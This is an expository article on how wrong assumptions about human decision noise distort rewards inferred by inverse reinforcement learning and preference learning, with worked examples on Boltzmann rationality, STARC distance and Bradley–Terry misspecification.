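# How Wrong Assumptions About Human Noise Distort Rewards Inferred by Inverse Reinforcement Learning

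## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and how errors are measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL is related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices.

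Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks they can demonstrate but cannot easily write down as a formula. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes. In imitation learning, the inferred reward only has to help a machine copy the demonstrator, so it hardly matters whether it matches the demonstrator's preferences. The aim of preference elicitation is to learn those preferences, so a wrong reward is a failure even if the machine copies well.

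Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, called the behavioural model. Someone who takes a wrong turning, for example, may want to go that way or may be lost. The usual models describe a person who does what is best, with some random noise. Real people discount the future unevenly and tend to avoid risk, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. A difference between the assumed model and the one that produced the data is called a misspecification. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate behavioural model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Misspecification may be manageable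 in the first case, but may be insurmountable in practice in the second.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

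For example, a commuter chooses each morning between two routes from home to work. The train goes straight there and is on time four days in five. Arriving on time gives a reward of 6 and arriving late a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. The other route is to stop at a café, for a reward of 2, then walk to work, for a reward of 4. Nothing after arrival counts. With γ = 0.9, the café route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6.

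Those two numbers, 5 and 5.6, are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and this commuter's policy is determined by one number, the probability p of heading for the café. The policy's expected total reward, written J, is 5 + 0.6p. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy order, so for the commuter, policies with a higher p rank higher.

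### Three models of the person

Ng and Russell assumed optimality, meaning that the person always takes an action with the highest value. This assumption is simple but brittle, because a single unusual choice can change the inferred reward. If a commuter chooses the café on nineteen mornings out of twenty and the train on the other, the assumption implies that the commuter is indifferent between the two.

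Most later work allows for mistakes. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for which Skalse and Abate cite Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open in state s. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. (Many papers call β a temperature, although a higher value means less noise.) At β = 0 the commuter tosses a coin. At β = 1 the gap of 0.6 between the two action values sends the commuter to the café on 65% of mornings, and at β = 5 on 95%.

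This is a strong assumption, because the log odds of choosing one action over another must equal β times the difference in their values in every state. Mistakes that lose little value are common, and mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss grows. Two mistakes that lose the same value are equally likely, even if a real person would find one more tempting.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, comes from Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis of 2010. The person maximises the expected value of

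Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ),

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness that is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is a weight. So the person collects reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" action value in the place of Q:

Qsoft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ α ln Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, b) / α) ].

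A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes mistakes but values each action as if none would follow, whereas the soft values take later randomness into account. Suppose that two equally good footpaths lead from the café to work, each worth 4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann probability of choosing the café stays at 65%. With α = 1, the soft value of being at the café rises from 4 to 4 + ln 2, about 4.69, and the probability of choosing it rises to 77%. Skalse and Abate defend the soft-value model with a traveller who chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster route with changes. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, because one missed connection ruins the other plan. That seems right for train connections, but it is less clear whether anyone values a café more because it has a second, identical footpath.

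### Fitting a reward to the record

With a behavioural model in place, every candidate reward assigns a probability to every observed action. Maximum likelihood picks the reward under which the whole record is most probable, that is, the R that maximises

Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ; R)

over all observed pairs of state and action. Say the learner watches the commuter for 100 mornings and counts 65 visits to the café. If β = 1, the best-fitting gap between the two action values solves exp(gap) = 65/35, which gives 0.62. The true gap is 0.6.

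Bayesian inference uses the same likelihood but keeps a whole distribution over rewards. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward and multiplies it by the probability of the record under that reward:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ; R).

Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses, a gap of +0.6 in favour of the café and a gap of −0.6, and they start out equally probable. Each café morning multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by exp(0.6) = 1.82, and each train morning divides them by the same factor. After three café mornings in a row, the odds are 6 to 1. After the full hundred mornings, with 30 more at the café than on the train, they are about 66 million to one. As data accumulate, the prior usually stops mattering and the posterior concentrates on the rewards that maximum likelihood would choose. This confidence depends on the behavioural model, and the calculation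 does not lower it when the model is wrong.

What, then, does the learner converge to when the person does not follow the model? Write p(a | s) for the real policy. With more and more data, the average log-likelihood of a reward R tends to the average of ln π(a | s; R) over the states the person visits and the actions the person really takes. That average splits in two:

average of ln π(a | s; R) = average of ln p(a | s) − average of ln( p(a | s) / π(a | s; R) ).

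The first term on the right does not depend on R. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real policy and the one the model predicts for R, weighted by how often the person visits each state. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Maximising likelihood is therefore the same as minimising this policy divergence, and the fit selects the reward whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour. The person's actual reward affects the fit only through the behaviour it produced.

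For example, a person chooses every day among coffees with zero, one or two sugars, and the learner assumes that each sugar adds a value of θ, with β = 1. In fact the person likes sugar, deliberately takes the sweetest cup on 40% of days, and picks a cup at random on the rest. They therefore choose zero, one and two sugars 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. The learner's best fit is θ = 0.64, which predicts about 15%, 29% and 55% and leaves a divergence of 0.024 that more data will not remove. The sign of θ is right, but its size reflects how often the person picks at random, so the learner would infer the same 0.64 for someone who craved sugar ten times as much and was equally careless.

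In that example the misfit is visible because one parameter has to account for three frequencies. If the learner can choose a separate reward for every state and action, the misfit disappears. Any policy that gives every action some positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, which can be found by setting each action value to ln π(a | s) / β and solving for the rewards that produce those values. Skalse and Abate build their 2023 theory on this exact-fit case, in which the learner infers a reward whose predicted policy equals the observed one. A flexible learner can therefore fit a person's behaviour perfectly with the wrong behavioural model, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right.

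### Many rewards behind one policy

Even with the right model, the recorded behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. The commuter's morning choices determine only the difference between two action values, and that difference depends on four separate rewards. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour under each standard model. Under both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

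Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward earlier or later. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, step t adds γᵗ⁺¹ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗ Φ(sₜ) to the discounted total. Each positive term cancels against the negative term of the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. For the commuter, set Φ to 4 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The stop at the café is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 and the walk onwards 4 − 4 = 0, but the whole route is still worth 5.6. The new reward describes a person who goes for the coffee, while the original describes one who mostly enjoys the walk, yet both predict the same behaviour. The terms cancel only when the total is discounted at the same γ used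 in the added terms.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the expected value. In the train example, the reward was 6 for arriving on time and 1 for arriving late. Rewards of 4 and 9 would give the same expected value, since 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 is also 5. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the commuter prefers to be on time or late. Transitions that never occur can have any reward.

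This does little harm as long as the model is right and the environment stays the same, because both transformations leave the learner with a reward that ranks every policy as the true one does. But if the trains became less reliable, the two commuters would no longer behave alike, and Skalse and Abate find that robust transfer to new environments cannot be guaranteed.

The optimality model narrows down the reward far less, because it only specifies which actions are best. With one state and three actions, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) both make the third action best but rank the other two differently. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

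### Three measures of error

Measuring how badly a wrong behavioural model distorts the inferred reward requires a way to compare rewards. The straight-line distance between two rewards, treated as lists of numbers, is the square root of their summed squared differences. This measure can mislead because rewards that rank policies identically can be far apart, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders can be close together. Let R be the reward (0, 1, 2) for three actions in a single state. R and 100R are about 221 apart, yet they rank all policies the same way. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.045, although the best policy under one is the worst under the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for rewards in general.

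Parameter distance does still limit how much true reward can be lost by acting on the inferred reward. If no entry of the inferred reward is off by more than δ, the total for each policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Confusing 0.01R with −0.01R therefore loses little in absolute terms, because the rewards themselves are small. But reward has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves the person's preferences unchanged, so a loss is meaningful only relative to the range between the best and worst available policies. Parameter distance is informative when a known β and a known set of features fix the scale, but it can be close to useless otherwise.

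Another approach ignores the numerical values and compares the order in which rewards rank policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same policy order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Sharing a policy order is the right notion of sameness for a learner that has to choose among policies, but it is a crude measure of error, because a reward that swaps two nearly equal policies fails the test just as a reward that reverses the entire ranking does. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe their earlier analysis as somewhat blunt for this reason.

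STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison") measures how far two rewards are from being the same in that sense. STARC is a family of measures, and Skalse and Abate use one that first replaces each reward with the shortest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. A reward's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This step removes differences in timing and outcome that don't affect the order of policies. To remove differences in scale, they then divide each resulting reward by its length, unless the length is zero. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

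With one state and three actions, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) have a STARC distance of 0.5. Potential shaping in a single state adds the same constant to all three actions, and S'-redistribution changes nothing because every action has only one outcome. Subtracting the mean therefore gives the shortest version of each reward, (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), both of length √2. Dividing each by its length gives two vectors that differ by (0, −1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. The STARC distance is half that length.

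A distance of 0 means the same policy order and a distance of 1 the opposite order. A reward under which all policies are equally good lies 0.5 from any reward under which they are not. Two rewards of length 1 that are orthogonal, or at right angles, have a distance of about 0.71, which is half the √2 between them as vectors. Skalse and Abate say that a distance near 0.5 means that two rewards are roughly orthogonal, but this does not follow from their formula. For two rewards of length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees or, when both have a mean of zero, to a correlation of one half. The rewards in the example are such a pair. They agree that the first action is the worst but disagree about which of the others is best. An error of 0.5 is serious, but it does not mean that nothing has been learned.

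The argument for STARC depends on its link to regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and inferred rewards of 0, 2 and 1. A learner that maximises the inferred reward picks the second action and gets a true reward of 1 instead of 2, a loss of half the range. A learner that accepts any new policy whose inferred reward is at least as high as the old one's can lose more. If it switches from the third action to a coin toss between the first and second, the inferred reward stays at 1 but the true reward drops from 2 to 0.5, a loss of three quarters of the range.

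Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on losses of this kind. Let J₁ be the expected total under the true reward and J₂ the expected total under the inferred one. For any given environment there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × distance.

There is also a constant L, greater than zero, such that for every pair of rewards, some switch of policies that is no worse under the inferred reward loses at least L × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × distance. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for small worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The result is less informative in practice, because the bounds alone do not convert a distance of 0.1 into a percentage of reward lost, and the worst case covers every pair of policies, including switches that no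 sensible learner would make. The paper describes its definition of regret as fairly strong.

To see how the measure behaves outside the worst case, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and recorded the regret from optimising the wrong reward of each pair. A STARC distance much like the one above, but with a different standardising step, had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. EPIC, an earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues that removes potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, had a correlation of 0.778. In a continuous simulation called Reacher, where the distance has to be estimated from samples, the results were much less reliable. The distances there run from 0 to 2 because they leave out the halving. A reward that differed from the original only by potential shaping came out at 0.90, although the true distance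 was 0, and the negated reward came out at 1.71. The sampled distances still put the test rewards in the expected order, so in an environment of that size they can be used to tell which of two inferred rewards is closer to the true reward, but not how close either one is.

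## A wrong noise curve in simple choices

The effect of a wrong behavioural model is easiest to see in a single choice between two options. If a person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability that they choose X over Y depends only on the gap between the two values:

P(X over Y) = σ(gap), where σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and AI developers commonly use it to turn people's comparisons of a language model's answers into rewards. The function from gap to probability is the noise curve, or link function. A learner inverts this curve by measuring the fraction p of choices in which the person picks X, then computing the gap that would produce p. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the person's real noise curve has a different shape, the computed gap is wrong.

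### Two per cent of random answers

Suppose someone values C at 0, B at 4 and A at 8. They follow the Boltzmann formula on 98% of questions and pick at random on the other 2%, perhaps because they didn't read the question. The learner assumes no answers are random. It observes many choices between B and C and between A and C, and sets the value of C to zero.

Without the random answers, the person would choose B over C 98.20% of the time and A over C 99.97% of the time. The random answers lower these figures to 97.24% (0.98 × 0.9820 + 0.01) and 98.97%. The learner infers values from the log odds of these lower frequencies, which are about 3.56 for B and 4.56 for A.

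The learner ranks the options correctly but gets their relative values wrong. A is worth twice as much as B, but the learner infers that it is worth only 1.28 times as much. This error can lead to bad choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the learner must choose, on the person's behalf, between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The gamble is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to the person, and B is worth 4. The learner values the gamble at 0.7 × 4.56 = 3.19 and B at 3.56, so it chooses B. It makes the same mistake whenever the chance of A is between 50% and 78%.

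A loses much more than B because a Bradley–Terry learner infers the size of a gap from how rarely the person picks the worse option, and random answers increase a very low rate by a larger factor. Without random answers, the person would pick C over A about once in 3,000 choices. Random answers raise that to about once in 97, a 31-fold increase, which lowers the log odds of picking A by about 3.4. They raise the rate of picking C over B only from 1.8% to 2.8%, which lowers the log odds of picking B by about 0.4.

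The inferred gap changes with p at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)), the derivative of the log odds. The table shows this rate at four values of p, and the gap the learner infers if the person answers at random 2% of the time and otherwise chooses the better option with probability p.

| p | True gap | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 11.1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 101 | 3.90 |
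| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,001 | 4.50 |

The random answers hardly affect the result when a choice is fairly even, but they determine most of it when a choice is near-certain. Because the person picks the worse option at least 1% of the time, the learner can never infer a reward gap above ln 99, or about 4.6. An option worth 80 would therefore look almost the same as one worth 8.

A different noise curve would not remove this fragility. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider every smooth, symmetric, increasing curve that approaches 0 and 1 only as the gap grows without limit. Such a curve flattens near 0 and 1, so a small error in a probability there becomes a large error in the inferred gap. They prove that a predicted preference can therefore be arbitrarily sensitive to a small change in another preference that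 is close to certain.

In their example, people choose i over k 99% of the time and k over j 2% of the time, and two Bradley–Terry models have to predict the choice between i and j. Both match the second figure exactly and the first to within one percentage point, one at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. The first model predicts that people choose i over j 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the first model, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

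Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The training data favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time and never compared the first with the third. As they varied how often the data favoured the second animal over the third, the trained model's preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the jumps occurred where the theory does not predict high sensitivity, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact formula.

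Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same way about 75–85% of the time on average. If all questions were alike, 80% consistency would mean that people pick their favourite 89% of the time. The factor at that rate is 10, so typical risky choices are not in the worst region. The danger is greater for lopsided comparisons, where nearly everyone agrees and a few careless answers make up most of the dissent.

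### Which pairs the person compared

The error also depends on which pairs the learner asks people to compare. Even with the wrong noise curve, maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the real choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry learner weights each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

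In the example above, the learner never saw a choice between A and B. The true gap between them is 4, so the person would choose A over B 97.24% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts B at 3.27 and A at 6.55, and the learner correctly takes the gamble. The ratio of these values is exactly two to one only because the true values are evenly spaced, but the learner does not need this exact ratio to choose correctly. About one comparison of A with B for every fifty of each other pair is enough to make it prefer the gamble.

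The extra comparisons also show that something is wrong, because the inferred value gaps don't add up. The gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but the log odds give 3.56 for each of the two smaller gaps, a total of 7.12, and only 4.56 for the large one. Choices against C alone produce no such contradiction, and they look exactly like those of someone who never answers at random and values A at 4.56.

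### When the relative weights survive

Many learners describe options by features, such as the quietness and brightness of a flat, and infer how much weight the person puts on each feature rather than a separate value for each option. These learners must do more than rank a few observed options correctly, because they will use the weights to rank new options with other mixtures of features. They can tolerate an error in the overall scale of the weights, which has the same effect as a wrong β, but they must get the ratios between the weights right.

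Econometricians worked out in the 1980s when a wrong noise curve leaves these ratios intact. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions for choices among several options. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), proved a general version for regression. Let x be the list of differences in features between two options, w the person's true weights and t = w·x the true gap in value. The choice may depend on t through any noise curve at all, as long as it depends on x in no other way. Li and Duan then require three things:

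- The learner's loss is a convex function of the predicted gap. Minus the log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model meets this requirement.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For every set of weights v, the average of v·x over all pairs with the same true gap t is a linear function of t.

Under these conditions the learner recovers w up to a multiplicative constant, even though it assumes the wrong curve.

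The proof starts with any candidate weights v and replaces each prediction v·x with its average over all pairs with the same t. Because the loss is convex and the choice depends on x only through t, this averaging cannot raise the expected loss. By the third condition, the averaged prediction is a linear function of t. For pairwise comparisons in random order, it is d × t for some number d, which is the prediction given by the weights d × w. So for any candidate v, some multiple of the true weights w fits at least as well, and the best fit must be a multiple of w. If the person chooses better options more often, that multiple is positive.

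Suppose a renter values quiet and light equally, with a weight of 1 on each, and answers at random 2% of the time. The differences between flats follow independent normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 for quiet and 6 for light. Among pairs of flats whose true values differ by t, the average difference is t/37 in quiet and 36t/37 in light. Both are linear in t, so the theorem applies. The learner infers a weight of about 0.8 for each feature, so it underestimates how much the renter cares about both but still ranks every flat correctly.

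Changing only the pairs can make the wrong noise curve reverse a ranking. Suppose that in half of the pairs, the two flats differ by one unit of quiet and are equally light, while in the other half, they differ by six units of light and are equally quiet. A gap of 1 now always comes from quiet and a gap of 6 always from light, so the average difference in quiet is 1 when t = 1 but 0 when t = 6. With the matching negative values for pairs in the opposite order, these points do not lie on a line. The learner infers a weight of 0.977 for quiet and 0.729 for light, because the random answers distort the large gaps most. Now suppose a flat has five more units of light than the renter's current one and four fewer of quiet. It is better by 1, but the learner computes 5 × 0.729 − 4 × 0.977 = −0.26 and rejects it.

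The condition on the features holds for every elliptically symmetric distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal probability are ellipses around a common centre, such as the normal distribution. Real features often have very different distributions. The condition fails when a quantity and its square are both features, and it usually fails for yes-or-no features. Ruud conceded that his assumption was too restrictive to apply generally. The theorem is still useful to a learner that picks its own questions, because the learner can try to choose pairs for which the condition roughly holds.

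The requirement that the choice depends only on t rules out noise that varies from one kind of question to another. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this problem for language models, where people may choose between answers much less reliably on some prompts than on others. Choices between two answers reveal only the gap in reward divided by the scale of the noise, so doubling both for one prompt doesn't change how often people choose each answer. If two prompts have the same gap of 2 but the noise on the second is twice as large, people choose the better answer 88% of the time on the first and 73% on the second. A learner that assumes equal noise infers gaps of 2 and 1. It ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but the gaps it infers can't be compared across prompts.

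### Detecting a wrong curve

Econometricians often compare ratios of weights because the scale of the weights depends on the assumed noise. *RUM-NN* (2025) simulated choices with Gumbel noise, the kind that produces the Boltzmann formula. A probit model, which assumes normal noise, failed to recover the true weights, and the paper attributes this to a mismatch in scale. In such a case, the ratios may be correct even though each weight looks wrong.

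Ordinary measures of statistical uncertainty do not reveal the harder cases. *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets* (2026), a study of how consumers choose among groups of similar products, notes that an estimate based on the wrong noise distribution converges to a "pseudo-true" value. It recommends standard errors that allow for a wrong model. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for one popular correction of this kind in discrete choice, because a wrong model usually makes the estimate itself wrong. The two positions are compatible. In the first example, a corrected interval would accurately show how precisely the data determine the estimate for B, but with more data it would narrow around 3.56, while the true value is 4.

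Extreme cases provide a more direct check. *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (2026) tests how quickly the rarer choice disappears as a feature becomes extreme. Under the usual logit and probit models, which assume logistic and normal noise, it disappears very quickly. If people make large mistakes more often than these models allow, it disappears more slowly. But a slow decline can also occur with the usual noise if value grows only with the logarithm of the feature, so that each further unit adds less. The test can show that the standard model is wrong, but this result alone does not show whether the error lies in the noise or in the values, a distinction that matters when a learner is trying to infer what the person values.

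### Learning without a fixed noise curve

A learner can also infer rewards without assuming a particular noise curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of choosing an answer rises with the gap in reward, following the same unknown curve in every comparison. It shows that if each prompt has at least three possible answers and the comparisons are varied enough, the data determine the rewards up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. This works because the reward gaps between three answers must add up, the same property that exposed the random answers above. Most curves would produce gaps that don't add up, so the learner can rule them out.

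Kallus tested this with simulated choices whose noise curve is an equal mixture of two logistic curves, σ(4(gap − s)) and σ(4(gap + s)). At s = 0 the mixture is an ordinary logistic curve. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat in the middle, so a gap of 1 gives a choice probability of only 56%, while a gap of 2 gives 94%. A learner that assumes the ordinary curve would infer gaps of about 0.06 and 0.69, making the second more than eleven times as large as the first rather than twice as large. Random answers cause the opposite distortion, because they shrink large gaps.

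Kallus trained on 1,000 comparisons and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models that assumes the Bradley–Terry curve, did well at s = 0 and got worse as s grew. A method that estimates the curve from the data did best at every value of s. A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a separate reward model in place of human judges. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic shape. The more flexible methods were affected less, although two of them were unstable. Kallus ran this experiment only four times and says its results should be read qualitatively.

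Another option is to use only the direction of each preference. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports tests in which the true noise curve is a straight line but most of the competing algorithms assume a logistic one. Most of them performed significantly worse than before, while the performance of the paper's own method, which estimates only which of two policies people prefer and not by how much, stayed about the same. This works because a wrong curve usually preserves the direction of a preference even when it distorts the size.

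If the questions involve risk, knowing which option a person prefers can also reveal how much more they value one outcome than another. Chen and Liu infer utilities from choices between lotteries, assuming that the noise is Gumbel and that utility rises with the outcome at a diminishing rate. They prove that the inferred utilities approach the true ones under certain conditions on the lotteries. Their proof does not cover cases where the assumed kind of noise is wrong, but the choice of questions can help there too. If the person from the first example is offered B for certain or the 70% chance of A, they will choose the gamble 83% of the time, even with the random answers. This majority shows that A is worth more than 1.43 times as much as B (1/0.7), which rules out the ratio of 1.28 that the learner inferred from choices against C. The log odds are now 1.55 and the true gap is 1.6, so the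 random answers reduce the inferred gap by only 0.05, whereas they reduced the inferred value of A by 3.4.

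## Departures that leave the inferred reward intact

In single choices, a learner with the wrong noise curve can still rank the options correctly. Most behaviour is a sequence of choices, though, and an action matters partly for what it leads to. For this setting, Skalse and Abate worked out in 2023 exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. They treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward R and returns a policy f(R). The learner assumes f, but the person's behaviour really comes from another function, g. If the person's true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and infers a reward R′ that reproduces it:

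f(R′) = g(R\*).

This analysis assumes the learner has unlimited data, which determines the person's policy exactly. Any error in R′ therefore comes from the wrong model, not from a small sample.

### What counts as harmless

Skalse and Abate use two standards of success. The weaker one requires R′ to have the same optimal policies as R\*, which is enough for a learner that will carry out the best policy. The stricter one requires R′ to rank policies in the same order as R\*. A learner needs this if it may have to use a worse policy, perhaps because a budget rules out the best one.

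Call two rewards equivalent if they agree by the chosen standard. The model f is then robust to g, or tolerates g, if four conditions hold:

- f and g are different functions.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. This means that f would lead to a good enough reward if it were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
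- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. This means that the learner infers a good enough reward from behaviour that g produced.

The third condition can be a problem for a Boltzmann learner, because its model gives every action a positive probability and a real person may never take some actions. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such actions as very rare, which would make the problem minor.

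Checking these conditions for every possible g would be hopeless, but a short lemma makes it unnecessary. Let t be any transformation that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. If f satisfies the second condition, then f tolerates g exactly when g differs from f and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, for some such t.

So the harmless departures are those in which the person behaves just as the assumed model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

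Suppose first that g(R) = f(t(R)). The learner infers an R′ with f(R′) = g(R\*) = f(t(R\*)). By the second condition, R′ is equivalent to t(R\*), which is equivalent to R\*, so the learner has succeeded. Now suppose instead that f tolerates g. By the third condition, for each R there is at least one reward that f maps to the policy g(R). Let t(R) be one such reward, so that f(t(R)) = g(R). The fourth condition then implies that t(R) is equivalent to R, so t is a transformation of the required kind.

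### What the three models tolerate

With this lemma and a few separate arguments, Skalse and Abate find everything that each standard model tolerates:

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same policy order |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any person who takes every action sometimes and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only a wrong β, the same in every state |
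| Maximum causal entropy | Any g of the form f(t(R)), where t preserves the optimal policies; no simpler description is known | Only a wrong α, the same in every state |
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing, and the model fails even when it is correct |

Rewards with the same policy order differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which leave a Boltzmann policy unchanged, and by a positive scale factor c. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies every gap between action values by c, which has the same effect as multiplying β by c. So applying the Boltzmann model to an equivalent reward always gives a Boltzmann policy, though β may differ. Because c may differ from one reward to another, β can depend on the person's reward function as a whole, but not on the state. The inferred policy order is therefore still correct for someone who takes more care in every decision because they have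 more at stake overall. The same argument holds for maximum causal entropy, except that multiplying the reward by c is equivalent to dividing α by c.

The optimality model tolerates no departures because it depends only on which actions are optimal. A transformation t that preserves the optimal policies doesn't change those actions, so f(t(R)) always equals f(R), and the lemma allows no g other than f. Even this result assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If the person may settle on one of two equally good actions, the learner can't distinguish a tie from a preference. The model cannot meet the stricter standard at all, because knowing the best action does not determine how the others rank.

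Under the weaker standard, the entry for Boltzmann rationality allows by far the widest range of departures. The best action in each state under the inferred reward is always the one the person takes most often. How often the person takes the other actions affects the size of the inferred values but not which value is highest. The best action is therefore the same no matter how often the person picks the second-best action rather than the third, how quickly mistakes become rarer as they forfeit more reward, or whether the person is more careful at home than at work. The theorem also covers learners that assume other noise curves, as long as their model makes the optimal actions the most frequent ones and can fit every policy that gives all actions a positive probability.

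A person who answers 2% of questions at random meets this condition, since random answers never make a worse option the most frequent choice. Yet in the earlier example, such answers led the learner to reject a gamble the person would have preferred. The two results are consistent because the theorem covers only the environment in which the learner observed the person. The gamble was a new option, and its value depended on how far apart the inferred values were.

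The theorem also requires a learner that can reproduce the person's policy exactly. Learners that describe options by a few weighted features often can't. Skalse and Abate argue that restricting the possible rewards leaves their results largely unaffected, but this holds only if the remaining rewards can still reproduce the observed behaviour. Otherwise the third condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

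### Where the weaker standard still fails

Neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum causal entropy model is robust to the other, even under the weaker standard, although the two look similar. Suppose the commuter has two equally good footpaths from the café to work, and the reward for the train rises from 5 to 5.8, making it better than the café route, which is worth 5.6. A commuter who follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 also values having a choice of footpaths, which adds 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.62, to the soft value of going to the café. They therefore go to the café on 60% of mornings, and a Boltzmann learner wrongly concludes that the café route is better.

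The opposite mistake occurs with the original numbers. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 goes to the café on 65% of mornings because it is better by 0.6. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy with α = 1 attributes 0.62 of the café's appeal to the choice of footpaths, so it infers that the café route itself is worse than the train by 0.02. These reversals happen only when the options are fairly close in value, but they happen even with unlimited data, and the learner's model fits the behaviour perfectly in both cases.

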